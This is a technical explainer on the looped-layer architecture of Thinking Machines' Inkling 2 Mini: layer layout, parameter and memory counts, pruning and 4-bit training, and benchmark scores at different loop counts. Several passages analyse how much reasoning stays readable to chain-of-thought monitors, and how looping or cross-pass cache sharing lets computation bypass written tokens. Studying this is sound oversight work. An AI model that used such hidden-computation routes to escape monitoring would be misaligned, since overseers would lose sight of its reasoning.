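# Looped middle layers in Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini model

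## What Inkling 2 Mini is, and the basics of a transformer

Inkling 2 Mini is an open-weight language model that Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's AI company, released on 20 November 2026. Anyone can download it. The model takes in text and images and writes text. Unlike most language models, it runs its middle layers three times for every token (a word or a piece of a word), using the same stored numbers each time. Engineers call this kind of model a looped transformer, or a recurrent-depth model.

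Inkling 2 Mini has 26.4 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, according to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026). It takes up about 20GB of memory. At the common 16 bits per weight it would take up about 53GB, but the lab trained most of the weights in NVFP4, an Nvidia format with four bits per number, and the last four layers in the eight-bit format MXFP8. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, reports in *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) that the model can work with one million tokens of text at one time, a limit called the context window, and that its Apache 2.0 licence permits modification and commercial use.

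A file of that size fits on a good laptop. Ollama, a program for running models locally, requires a Mac with at least 32GB of memory, according to its download page, *inkling-2-mini*. The lab ran its own demonstration offline on a flight, using a MacBook Pro with 48GB. Machines with less memory can run compressed copies, with some loss of quality. Unsloth, a company that compresses open models, reports in its guide *Inkling 2 Mini* that an 8.49GB version has the same most likely next token as the full-precision version 90.6% of the time.

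The Mini is the smallest member of a family that began in July 2026. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) introduced a 975-billion-parameter model that accepts text, images and audio, and Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) introduced a 276-billion-parameter model two weeks later. The second generation began on 5 November with Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion parameters. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the lab first offered that model only through Tinker, its fine-tuning service, and planned to publish the weights a week later, once outside safety testing was complete. Alongside the Mini, the lab also released TML-d24-varloop-research, a research model in which users can set the number of passes through the looped layers. Most of what the lab knows about the effect of looping comes from experiments on this variable-loop model.

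### One token's way through a transformer

The loop is a small change to the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. For simplicity, this example treats each word of the prompt "The capital of Norway is" as one token. The model has to produce the next token, and it does most of that work at the position of the last word, "is".

The model first looks the token up in the embedding table, which holds one vector (a list of numbers, typically thousands long) for every token in the vocabulary. At this point the vector for "is" is the same as in any other sentence. Images also become vectors. In the first Inkling, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), a few small layers merge the pixels of each image patch into one vector, and the transformer then processes patches and words in the same way.

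The vector now goes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step, plus normalization, which keeps the numbers manageable, and shortcut connections, which carry the vector past each step. Papers often call this unit a layer, but Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architecture, prefers the word "block".

Attention moves information between tokens. From each token's vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of them shorter vectors. It compares the query of "is" with the keys of "The", "capital", "of", "Norway" and "is" itself, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. For a token at position t,

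weight(t, s) = exp(q_t · k_s / √d) / Σ_r exp(q_t · k_r / √d)

output(t) = Σ_s weight(t, s) × v_s

where q, k and v are the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and both sums run over positions up to and including t. No token can draw on a later one. If training has gone well, the weights on "capital" and "Norway" are large here, and the position of "is" picks up what it needs from them. A real layer does this several times in parallel with different queries and keys, and it also needs some way to tell near tokens from far ones. The Inkling models of July 2026 add a term for distance to the comparison itself.

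The feed-forward step then works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length.

Neither step replaces the vector. Each one computes a correction and adds it on. Leaving the normalization aside, a layer does this to the vector h:

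h ← h + attention(h)

h ← h + feedforward(h)

For each token, a single vector called the residual stream passes up through the layers, and each layer adds something to it. Every layer's input and output vectors have the same length, so an engineer can loop the output of layer 18 back into layer 7 without an adapter. How well the looped model works depends on training.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the running vector by an output matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. "Oslo" should have one of the highest. The software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next token.

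### The key-value cache

When the model starts again, it can reuse earlier results. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same however the text continues. The software that runs the model stores them in a key-value cache in memory and puts only the newest token through the layers.

Attention needs memory that grows with the text, because the model stores a key and a value for every token in every layer. With a full context of one million tokens, an ordinary 24-layer model would store 48 million of these vectors, even counting only one key and one value per token in each layer. Designers have ways to reduce this memory. In the first Inkling, as Hugging Face describes, five of every six layers attend only to a fixed window of nearby tokens, and the sixth attends to the entire context.

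### Mixture of experts

In a plain transformer, every token uses every weight. A mixture-of-experts model splits the feed-forward step of a layer into many smaller networks, called experts. A small trained component, the router, scores the experts for each token, and the layer runs only the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs. The first Inkling has 256 experts, of which the router picks six per token, and two more that every token uses. The Mini's router reportedly picks eight of 128. This figure comes second-hand from TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini*, a software directory's summary of the lab's model card.

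All 26.4 billion of the Mini's weights must be in memory, because the next token may go to different experts. But each token uses only 3.4 billion of them, about 13%, called the active parameters, whereas a plain model uses all its weights for every token. In a model without loops, the number of active parameters largely determines how much computation a token takes. Using so few weights per token is also why a 26-billion-parameter model can run at a tolerable speed on a laptop.

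### Why depth matters, and what writing does about it

A transformer can do a lot of work in parallel within one layer, but each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced for the current token and earlier ones. A chain of steps in which each depends on the last therefore has to run through successive layers, and the number of layers is fixed.

Suppose a prompt lists twenty people and the person each owes money to, in no particular order, then asks who you reach by following the debts nine steps from Ana. One attention step can look up Ana's creditor. The next lookup needs that name, so it has to happen in a higher layer, and each further lookup needs a higher layer still. Done this way, a model with 24 layers could do at most 24 lookups before producing an answer, and in practice fewer, since the layers also have to parse the question and prepare the output. A longer prompt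 gives each layer more material but does not raise this limit, because the path from the prompt to the first word of the answer still crosses each layer only once.

The number of layers limits a transformer more on some problems than on others. Adding sixteen numbers one after another takes fifteen steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on, takes only four rounds, and a transformer can do all the additions in a round at once. Depth is a limit on problems for which no one has found such a shortcut and the model hasn't learned one. It is therefore hard to judge from the number of layers alone how difficult a question a model can answer in one pass.

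A model can get around this limit by writing down its steps. If it writes "Ana owes Ben", the token "Ben" enters at the bottom of the stack and the next lookup can use all 24 layers, so nine lookups need nine short sentences. A model with L layers that writes n tokens before its answer can carry out a chain of about n × L dependent layer steps, instead of L. This written working is called the chain of thought. Labs now train models to produce it by reinforcement learning, and Raschka describes how the training signal comes from answers that a program can verify.

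The key-value cache preserves intermediate results from earlier tokens, but later tokens can use them only in layers above the one that produced them. What layer 20 computed for an earlier token is available to layer 21 of a later one, but never to layer 3. In an ordinary transformer, the only thing that gets from the top of the stack back to the bottom is the choice of a token. Long chains of reasoning must therefore pass through text, which a person or a monitoring program can read. The text may not be a complete or faithful account of what the model computed, but it is much easier to inspect than the vectors.

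### The idea of looping

A looped transformer sends the running vector through a group of layers, then sends the output through the same layers again before going on. Raschka explains the idea with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a 22-layer open-weight model from July 2026 that runs its entire stack twice. Each token passes through 44 layers, but the 23rd uses the same weights as the first, the 24th the same as the second, and so on. A conventional 44-layer model would need about twice the memory for its layers, but it could learn different weights for each one, while the looped model's weights have to work for both passes.

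Looping reduces only the number of stored weights. Running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 layers once, in both training and use. The key-value cache does not shrink either, because the running vector has changed by the time it returns to a layer, and the layer computes new keys and values from it. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between the two passes, which halved its size, but the model got worse and they released the version with separate caches.

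The term "recurrent depth" comes from a comparison with recurrent neural networks, an older design that also reuses its weights. Those networks apply the same weights to each token in turn and pass a state from one token to the next, whereas a looped transformer reuses weights at successive depths while processing the same token. It still relies on attention to bring in information from other tokens.

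Inkling 2 Mini stores 24 layers and repeats only some of them. Constantin (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*, reports that the layers form four blocks of six, and that the two middle blocks run three times and the outer two once. That gives 12 + 3 × 12 = 48 layer applications per token, twice the number of stored layers. The repeated layers are called the looped core, and one run through them is called a pass.

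Published counts of the Mini's active parameters also differ because the model reuses some of its weights. The lab's figure of 3.4 billion counts each weight once. The lab also gives 5.4 billion "weight activations per token", which counts a weight each time the model uses it and is therefore a better guide to the amount of computation. The difference of 2 billion is consistent with TrustList's figure of about one billion for each of the two extra passes. Ollama, Unsloth and Artificial Analysis all give 5.4 billion as the active count, but Artificial Analysis adds that a text token uses 3.1 billion distinct weights, 0.3 billion fewer than the lab's count. The missing weights may be the part of the model that handles images, which Unsloth distributes as a separate 639MB file. At 16 bits per weight, that file would hold about 0.3 billion weights.

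The loop gives the Mini the computation of a deeper model but no additional room for facts, so Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) is only half right that it makes the model work "like it had more parameters". Thinking Machines says that knowledge depends mostly on the total parameter count. With the loop, a calculation can pass through 48 layers between one written token and the next, instead of the 24 it would pass through if each layer ran once. None of the extra steps appear in the text. In a long task, most of the calculation's length still comes from writing many tokens. Artificial Analysis counted about 152,000 output tokens per task on its main test suite. At 48 layers per token, that allows a chain of about seven million layer steps, with a readable token after every 48.

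## How a token passes through the looped layers, and how they were trained

Inkling 2 Mini's layers form four blocks of six. Engineers call the first block the prelude and the last the coda, and each runs once per token. The two middle blocks are the looped core, which runs three times. Unsloth numbers the core as layers 6 to 17, so its count starts at zero, with the prelude as layers 0 to 5 and the coda as layers 18 to 23.

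In "The capital of Norway is", the vector for "is" enters at layer 0 and goes through the prelude as in any transformer. Layers 6 to 17 then add their corrections for the first time. The vector that comes out of layer 17 returns to layer 6, which multiplies it by the same matrices as before. Because the vector has changed since the first run, it produces a new query, the attention weights on "capital" and "Norway" can change, and the layer adds a different correction. After the third run, the vector goes on to layer 18, through the coda and to the output matrix.

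With P for the prelude, R for the looped core and C for the coda,

e = P(x)

h₁ = R(e), h₂ = R(h₁), h₃ = R(h₂)

y = C(h₃) = C(R(R(R(P(x)))))

where x stands for the embedding vectors of all the tokens so far and y for the vectors that the output matrix turns into scores. Hugging Face writes the 48 layer applications as 6 + 3 × 12 + 6 in a passage quoted by a Japanese news site, in らぼまる's *Thinking Machines Lab、Inkling 2 Miniを公開* (2026). The simplest looped transformer, which the project page *LT2* writes out, runs its whole stack of N layers T times and so has a depth of T × N. In the Mini only the 12 core layers get multiplied.

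### One loop or two

Two orders would give 48. The software could run layers 6 to 17 in sequence three times, or it could run layers 6 to 11 three times and then layers 12 to 17 three times. The formula above assumes the first order.

The order in which the layers run affects what the model can compute. In the example of the twenty debtors, suppose layer 8 looks up a creditor's name and layer 14 turns that name into the next question. With one loop over all 12 layers, a token completes both steps in sequence three times. With two separate loops, layer 8 finishes all its runs before layer 14 starts, so the token completes the sequence only once.

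Most descriptions of the model point to a single loop. In the passage that らぼまる quotes, the 12 middle layers run three times "in a loop", and Unsloth also treats layers 6 to 17 as one repeating range. The variable-loop model has the same layout, and Local Model Watch's *「TML-d24-varloop-research-GGUF」VLMモデル* (2026), a summary of that model's card, describes layers 6 to 17 as its variable-loop core. Constantin writes that the two middle blocks run three times, which could mean one loop over both blocks or a separate loop for each. These descriptions are all second-hand. The code that runs the model would settle the question because it has to specify the order.

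It is less clear whether the core gets its original input again at each pass, because the descriptions of the Mini above do not mention it. Some looped models do this by computing h₂ from both h₁ and the prelude's output e, a technique called input injection. Huang's *Part I* treats injection as a separate choice from which layers loop and how the model organizes the state it carries between passes. To separate the effects of these three choices, Huang trained models from scratch with the same size, depth and number of training tokens, then tested the resulting design rules in looped mixture-of-experts models that store 8.0 billion parameters.

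Even without it, the core doesn't lose its input altogether. Layers only add to the running vector, so, leaving aside any normalization between passes,

h₃ = e + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃

where Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ are the sums of the corrections from each pass. The prelude's output is still in the total, but its share may shrink as the corrections pile up. Injection would keep it strong. A related option is to give the layers some signal of which pass they are in. *LT2*, for instance, has a learned gate for each loop. If the Mini has nothing of the kind, a core layer can tell the first pass from the third only by what is in the vector.

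### Counting the weights

Local Model Watch's summary of the variable-loop card also gives about 1.0 billion weights for each extra pass, so the Mini's weight activations total about 5.4 billion (3.4 + 1.0 + 1.0).

A further pass adds much less than 3.4 billion to the count of active weights because it covers only the 12 core layers. The engineers' guide *Inkling 2 Mini & Looped Transformers* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives the count as 3.4 billion "per pass", but three such passes would total 10.2 billion.

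If 12 layers use 1.0 billion weights, each layer uses about 83 million. Assuming the prelude and coda layers are the same size, all 24 layers use about 2.0 billion when each runs once, which leaves about 1.4 billion outside the layers, in the embedding table, the output matrix and the part that processes images.

| Part of the model | Runs per token | Layer applications | Weight activations (billions, estimated) |
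|---|---|---|---|
| Prelude, layers 0–5 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Looped core, layers 6–17 | 3 | 36 | 3.0 |
| Coda, layers 18–23 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Embedding table and output matrix | 1 | none | 1.1 |
| Image encoder | images only | none | 0.3 |
| Total | | 48 | 5.4 |

The estimate for the image encoder comes from the size of the separate image file. Inkling 2 Small has an encoder of nearly the same size, 292 million parameters, according to a post on the Korean PyTorch community's forum, *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저* (2026). Judging by the sizes, the encoder is probably also why Artificial Analysis counts only 3.1 billion unique weights for text. If so, a text token has about 5.1 billion weight activations, and the published 5.4 billion includes an encoder that the token doesn't use. Even 5.1 billion slightly overstates the arithmetic, because looking up a token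 in the embedding table only copies one row.

Each expert has an estimated 8 million weights, assuming every layer has 128 experts of equal size. Outside the 1.4 billion, the model stores 25.0 billion weights in its 24 layers, or about 1,040 million per layer. A token uses 83 million of these, and the other 958 million or so belong to the 120 experts the router doesn't choose. The eight chosen experts then account for 64 million of the 83 million, and attention, the router and any experts that all tokens share account for the other 19 million. By this estimate, about 93% of the model's stored weights are in experts.

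### Different experts in different passes

The same layer can use different experts each time it runs, even though its weights don't change. Its router scores each expert by comparing the token's current vector with a stored vector for that expert, and the token's vector changes from pass to pass. A designer could prevent this by reusing the first pass's experts on later passes, but the published figure of 8 out of 128 experts doesn't show whether Thinking Machines did so.

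The number of distinct weights a token uses depends on whether the router picks the same experts on each pass. If it always picks the same eight, a token uses 3.4 billion distinct weights, however many passes it makes. If it picks entirely different experts on each of the three passes, each core layer uses 24 experts per token, 16 more than in one pass. At 8 million weights per expert, that adds about 1.5 billion weights over 12 layers. The total could therefore be anywhere from 3.4 to 4.9 billion, or 3.1 to 4.6 billion for text. Artificial Analysis's count of unique weights is exact only if the router's choices never change. Otherwise it is the count for a single pass.

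Expert routing also affects how repetitive the loop is. In a looped model without experts, every pass applies the same function to a new vector. With experts, training could divide the 128 so that some serve mainly the first pass and others mainly the third. Attention would still use the same weights on every pass, but most of the feed-forward computation would use different ones. The core would then behave more like 36 different layers, each with a smaller set of experts. Anyone who runs the model can check whether the experts divide this way by recording which ones the router picks at each pass.

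### What looping saves

An unlooped model with 48 layers of the same size would need about 51 billion parameters, 25 billion more than the Mini. Stored in the same number formats, it would take up about 34GB instead of 20GB, too much for a 32GB Mac, which can run the Mini.

As in any looped model, looping saves storage but not computation. Running a token through a weight matrix takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, so 5.4 billion weight activations mean about 11 billion operations per token, compared with about 7 billion if each layer ran once. The model also has to compare queries with keys, which it does three times as often in the core as it would if each layer ran once. For long texts, these comparisons can take up most of the computation, because their number grows with the square of the text's length each time a layer is applied, as *LT2* notes.

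Looping also doesn't save memory reads. A processor that generates one token at a time spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. The active part of the 12 core layers is too large for the processor's small, fast caches, so it has to be fetched again on each pass, even if the experts are the same. Thinking Machines includes "repeated reads across loops" in its theoretical speed figures for this reason. Each extra pass reads about 2GB more per token at the 16 bits per weight those figures assume. The model comes with a small drafting network that predicts several tokens ahead. The main model can then check these tokens together, so they share some of the reads.

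### The cache for each pass

*Looped Latent Attention* (O'Neill and Reid, 2026) describes separate keys and values for each pass as the standard arrangement in looped models. If the Mini does this, its key-value cache would hold 96 million vectors at full context, twice as many as an ordinary 24-layer model by the same simple count.

The actual number may be much lower. If the Mini keeps the first Inkling's pattern, in which only every sixth layer attends to the entire context, each six-layer block has one such layer, and the model needs 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 = 8 full-length caches instead of four. Either way, looping doubles the part that grows with the text. Aleinikov calls the one-million-token context a "trap" for people estimating how much memory they need. Unsloth's example settings allow about 32,000 tokens, and it advises going lower if memory is short.

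O'Neill and Reid found that a token's keys and values change in a simple way from one loop to the next, so a program can shrink such a cache by storing a compact code and rebuilding each pass's vectors when it computes attention. Fu (2026), in *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing*, goes further and lets earlier passes read the last pass's cache. Earlier work had found that this sometimes causes no loss of quality, but even models with identical training differed in whether their quality dropped.

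Fu's method makes sharing keys and values between passes more reliable by training the model in two stages. During pretraining, it randomly skips parts of the network, which pushes the vectors from successive passes towards a common limit. The second stage puts the final pass's keys and values into the first pass and trains the model to use them. In simulated long-context use with little memory, sharing raised throughput by up to 23.6%.

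Letting the first pass read the final pass's cache would also affect how much a model can work out between readable steps. With separate caches, as in an ordinary transformer, each of the 48 layer applications can use only results from lower ones. What the 40th computes for one token is available to the 41st for a later token, but never to the 10th. If the first pass reads the final pass's cache, results from layer 10's third run on one token can enter layer 10's first run on the next, 24 applications lower. While the model writes, a chain of dependent steps could then grow by 24 with every token without any of it passing through the choice of words. Letting later passes read the first pass's cache would not allow this, because results would still only move upwards.

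The Mini's limit of 48 layer steps between one written token and the next therefore holds if each pass has its own cache. Separate caches are usual, but the descriptions of the Mini above don't cover whether it has them.

### Training shared weights

Training a looped core differs from training ordinary layers in one respect. Training works by measuring how the error, or loss, would change if each weight were slightly larger, and then moving the weight in the direction that reduces the loss. A weight W in the core affects the result in three places, so this measure, the gradient, has three terms:

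∂L/∂W = g₁ + g₂ + g₃

where L is the loss and each g is the effect that W has through one of the passes. If a larger weight would help the first pass but hurt the third, the terms partly cancel and the update is a compromise. Three separate layers would have no such conflict, since each could move its own way.

### Pruning and healing

The Mini began as a model with more experts. Constantin reports that Thinking Machines cut two-thirds of them during training, then retrained what was left on one trillion tokens from a larger internal Inkling model. The lab calls this "pruning and healing".

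If the 128 experts in each layer are the third that remained after pruning, and the lab pruned every layer equally, each layer used to have 384. Each expert has about 8 million weights, so the model before pruning would have had about 75 billion parameters. Pruning need not change how many experts the router picks per token, so it can reduce a model's memory needs while leaving its computation per token the same. It saves memory by making each stored layer smaller, whereas looping does so by reusing stored layers to add depth.

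Pruning experts makes the model worse at first. Tokens that would have gone to a removed expert go to the next best one, which wasn't trained to handle them, and the layers above receive vectors unlike those they were trained on. In a looped core, a missing expert can cause this damage up to three times per token. The retraining lets the surviving experts and the router adjust, but some of the removed experts' knowledge may not come back, because fewer weights remain to store it.

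The phrase "from a larger internal Inkling model" could describe two methods. The larger model may have written the trillion tokens, and the Mini then trained on them as on any other text. Or the Mini may have learned to match the larger model's probabilities at each position, a method called distillation, which typically minimizes

L = Σ_t Σ_v p(v | t) × log( p(v | t) / q(v | t) )

where p is the larger model's probability for vocabulary item v at position t and q is the smaller model's. Ordinary training tells the model only which token came next. Distillation also tells it that "Oslo" was very likely, "a" fairly likely and "purple" almost impossible, so it learns more from each token. Constantin's summary fits both.

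Healing took roughly 3 × 10²² operations, not counting those the larger model needed to supply its part. This estimate assumes 5.4 billion weight activations per token, one trillion tokens, and the usual six training operations per weight per token, two for the forward calculation and four for the backward one.

### Weights in four bits

A four-bit number can take only 16 values, so NVFP4 gives each group of 16 weights a shared eight-bit scale. If a group's scale is 0.01 and one of its weights should be 0.032, that weight is 3.2 in units of the scale. The nearest values in the format are 3 and 4, so the computer stores 3 and later reads the weight as 0.030. MXFP8 uses eight bits per weight and one eight-bit scale for every 32 weights, and its steps are much finer. Including the scales, NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per weight and MXFP8 takes 8.25, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit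 Training*.

These numbers fit the size of the download. Hugging Face specifies that the expert weights come in the two formats. Using the estimates above, the experts in the first 20 layers would take 11.5GB in NVFP4, and those in the last four would take 4.2GB in MXFP8. The remaining 1.9 billion weights would take 3.7GB at 16 bits each. The total is about 19.5GB without the drafting network, close to the lab's figure of 20GB.

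The last four layers all belong to the coda, so all the experts in the looped core are in NVFP4. A rounding error in a core expert recurs whenever a later pass uses that expert, and each pass starts from a vector that already carries the errors of the one before. This is a reason to be wary of converting a looped model to four bits after training. The lab avoided that problem by training the Mini with the same rounded weights it now runs on, so training could compensate for the errors. The lab may have given the last four layers more bits because few or no layers come after them to correct a mistake before it reaches the scores, though this is a guess.

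Thinking Machines Lab has described its four-bit method in detail for Inkling 2 Small, and Mini's training may have followed it closely. In Small's training, the forward calculation, which produces the model's output, used NVFP4 in the expert layers, while the backward calculation, which produces the gradients, used MXFP8. The lab attributes this difference to the kinds of error each calculation can tolerate. Gradients are averages over many tokens, so random errors largely cancel out, but errors in a consistent direction build up over layers and training steps. To avoid this bias, the lab used stochastic rounding, which would round 3.2 to 3 with 80% probability and to 4 with 20%, so that the average is correct.

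In the lab's largest jobs, this made pretraining 8% faster and reinforcement learning 20% faster than MXFP8 alone. The hardware can multiply NVFP4 numbers three times as fast as MXFP8 numbers, but the overall gains were modest, probably because the backward calculation still used MXFP8 and training also spends time on other work, such as moving data between chips.

### What is still unclear

The model's weights are public, and several programs can run them, including llama.cpp and vLLM, according to TrustList. Outsiders can therefore inspect the code and weights to answer the open questions about the architecture: whether the middle blocks repeat as one unit, whether the prelude's output enters again at each pass, whether the layers get a signal of which pass they are in, and whether each pass has its own cache.

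The training history is another matter, since finished weights reveal little about it. The lab's full model card may answer some of the questions that the summaries leave open:

- How many tokens did the model train on before pruning, and what kind of text were they?
- Did it loop from the start of pretraining, or did the lab add the loop later?
- How did the lab decide which experts to remove, and did it take the same share from every layer?
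- Which larger Inkling model did the lab use for healing, and did it supply text, probabilities or both?
- How much reinforcement learning came after healing, and how much computation did the whole of the training take?

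## What looping adds: the unlooped comparison and the variable-loop model

Thinking Machines measured the effect of the loop in two ways. It trained a version of the model without loops, which helps show whether looping is worth the extra compute. It also scored the variable-loop model at different numbers of passes, which helps show which abilities depend on the extra passes.

### The version without loops

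Constantin reports that leaving out the loop made training 7.5% cheaper, but that the unlooped version needed 140% more compute at run time to match the looped one. The article doesn't name the benchmark on which the two versions matched, the unlooped version's size or how it used the extra compute. The Mini's published sizes narrow the possibilities.

The unlooped version probably used its extra compute to generate more text. A larger model could also use 2.4 times the compute, with about 13 billion weight activations per token instead of 5.4 billion, but it would also take 2.4 times as much compute per token to train, and the unlooped version took slightly less to train than the looped one. After training, a model of fixed size can use more compute only by writing a longer chain of thought or making several attempts at the same problem, and both produce more tokens. This fits the lab's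 description of the loop as helping the model reach the right answer with fewer tokens.

If the unlooped version has the same 24 layers and runs each once, it uses 3.4 billion weight activations per token. To use 2.4 times the Mini's compute, it would have to generate 2.4 × 5.4 / 3.4 = 3.8 times as many tokens. It would also need more cache memory than the looped model, even if the looped model keeps a separate cache for each pass and so stores twice as many keys and values per token.

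The 7.5% saving is harder to explain. For the same layers and the same number of training tokens, leaving out the loop should save 37% of the compute (2.0 of 5.4 billion weight activations), about five times the reported saving. Perhaps the looped version ran without its loop for most of its training. Looping on about 14% of the tokens would give a difference of 7.5%, which could happen if the lab added the loop late, for example around the time it pruned the experts. Or the unlooped version may have been larger, with about 5.0 billion active parameters, and would then need only 2.6 times as many tokens to match. The unlooped version may instead have trained on more text. Reinforcement learning could add to that, because the model writes its own training text at that stage, and a model that needs longer chains of thought takes more compute to train.

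The 140% also depends on the score at which the lab compared the two versions. Accuracy usually rises quickly with the first few thousand tokens of reasoning and then levels off. Once it levels off, the unlooped version might need many times the compute to gain one more point, and no amount of compute would take it past its maximum score. At a low target score, the difference could be small or even reversed.

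### When the loop pays for itself

Taken at face value, the two percentages give a break-even point. Let T be the compute that goes into training the looped model and U the compute that all its users spend running it over its lifetime. The totals are

looped: T + U

unlooped: 0.925T + 2.4U

The looped model is cheaper overall when 1.4U is greater than 0.075T, which means

U / T > 0.075 / 1.4 ≈ 0.054

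So the loop reduces total compute once run-time compute exceeds about 5.4% of training compute. This assumes the lab's 7.5% figure for training cost refers to computation. If it refers to money or chip hours, the result is only approximate.

Most widely used models would pass this point early. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model, so 5.4% of the training compute is enough to run about 16% as many tokens as the model trained on, assuming that it looped throughout. For every trillion training tokens, that is about 160 billion tokens of use, or about a million tasks at the 152,000 output tokens per task that Artificial Analysis counted. It would take fewer tasks if prompt tokens count too.

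The lab pays for training, and anyone who downloads the weights pays for the compute to run them. An open-weight developer therefore pays the extra 7.5%, while much of the benefit goes to others, except on the developer's own paid service.

The calculation also assumes that all the work is of the kind on which the lab made its comparison. Suppose a user only asks for facts that both versions can recall in equally short answers. The unlooped version, if it has the same 24 layers, then gives the same answers with 37% less compute, and the loop never pays for itself. For a mixture, let s be the share of the looped model's run-time compute that goes to tasks on which the 140% holds, with simple recall making up the rest. The unlooped version then needs 2.4sU + 0.63(1 − s)U, and the looped model comes out ahead when

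U / T > 0.075 / (1.77s − 0.37)

At s = 1, the break-even is again 5.4% of training compute. It rises to about 15% at s = 0.5, and below s = 0.21 there is no break-even. For someone who mainly wants a coding agent, s is far above 0.21, but for someone who wants short factual answers, it may be below.

### Scores at one, three and five passes

In the variable-loop model, a token goes through 24 layers with one pass through the looped layers, 48 with three and 72 with five, using about 3.4, 5.4 and 7.4 billion weight activations respectively. The weights are the same in each case. Thinking Machines used this model for its monitoring experiments because it allows cleaner comparisons between depths than separately trained models would.

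The lab's model card gives scores for one to five passes. Local Model Watch's copy of the table omits the columns for two and four passes for readability and adds the Mini for comparison. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | 1 pass | 3 passes | 5 passes | Inkling 2 Mini (3 passes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 0.7 | 47.4 | 48.2 | 48.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 39.7 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 77.9 |
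| SWE-bench Multilingual | 40.8 | 71.8 | 72.0 | 73.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 56.3 | 78.7 | 79.6 | 79.2 |
| BrowseComp | 29.4 | 65.7 | 71.0 | 76.0 |
| MCP Atlas | 70.0 | 79.4 | 80.0 | 82.7 |
| JobBench | 22.8 | 63.8 | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 25.7 | 36.6 | 37.6 | 36.7 |
| GDP.pdf | 4.6 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 16.8 |
| PerceptionBench | 45.5 | 53.9 | 52.7 | 57.5 |
| MMMU Pro | 63.6 | 71.4 | 73.2 | 74.9 |
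| OmniDocBench v1.6 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 92.5 | 92.8 |

The first four benchmarks test coding, the next four test search, tool use and office work, and the last four use images. Every score rises from one pass to three, by 23 points on average. From three passes to five, nine scores rise and three fall, and the average gain is 0.8 points. Each token takes about 59% more compute at three passes than at one, and about 37% more at five than at three.

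The table has no scores for two passes, so it doesn't show whether the model needs three. The second pass could bring nearly all of the gain, or the second and third could contribute equally. The difference matters for speed because dropping from three passes to two would save about a billion weight activations per token.

Many of the differences between three and five passes are too small to mean much. SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard has only 51 tasks, and the percentages fit four runs of each task, or 204 attempts. If so, the model succeeded 161 times with three passes, 160 with five and 81 with one. The same caution applies to the 1.2-point drop on PerceptionBench.

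BrowseComp, whose questions have answers that are hard to find on the web, is the clearest exception. Its score rises by another 5.3 points after the third pass. The full benchmark has 1,266 questions, so if the lab ran all of them, the model answered about 67 more correctly. MMMU Pro, which consists of university-level questions with images, has the next largest gain, 1.8 points.

Even at five passes, though, the variable-loop model scores below the Mini on BrowseComp. When both models use three passes, the Mini is 10 points ahead on BrowseComp and 14 points behind on JobBench. On most other tests they are within four points of each other. The number of passes can't explain the two large gaps, so the models must have learned different things in training. Comparisons across the first three columns avoid this problem because the weights don't change.

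### Why the coding scores fall so far at one pass

The difference is largest on DeepSWE, where the model solves almost no tasks with one pass and nearly half with three. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, DeepSWE's tasks are written from scratch and their solutions are never submitted to the public projects concerned, which limits the chance that a model has already seen them in training. The model works alone in a sealed environment without internet access, and a hand-written program then checks whether the software behaves correctly.

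On long tasks, a moderate loss of ability can cause a very large drop in score. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98.5% of the time finishes 47% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 90.5% of the time finishes 0.7%. This is only an illustration, since real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, but it shows that the passes could produce a gap of 47 points without accounting for all of a model's coding ability.

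The variable-loop model can still write working code with one pass, solving 56.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Those tasks come from well-known public projects and are generally easier than DeepSWE's. Their fixes have also been online for years, so a model may have partly memorized them, and recalling them doesn't seem to require extra passes.

### Why most scores level off after three

Several mechanisms could make later passes less useful. The running vector may simply stop changing. A looped core can have a fixed point, a vector h* that comes out of the core just as it went in:

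R(h*) = h*

If each pass multiplies the vector's distance from a fixed point by a constant factor below 1, the corrections shrink quickly. With a factor of 0.3, for example, 2.7% of the original distance is left after three passes and 0.2% after five, so the last two passes can hardly affect the answer. Ma (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, deliberately trains models to approach fixed points because the path to them then matters less, which reduces the compute needed to train and run the model.

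In mixture-of-experts models, later passes may also repeat the work of earlier ones. *Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li et al., 2026) found that the routers in such models tend to choose the same experts on every loop, so the extra loops add computation but not variety. The vectors also grow more variable as corrections pile up, which makes deep loops unstable. The paper addresses these problems with a separate router for each loop, smaller corrections and a fresh copy of the input at every loop. If the variable-loop model lacks these features, it may have the same problems.

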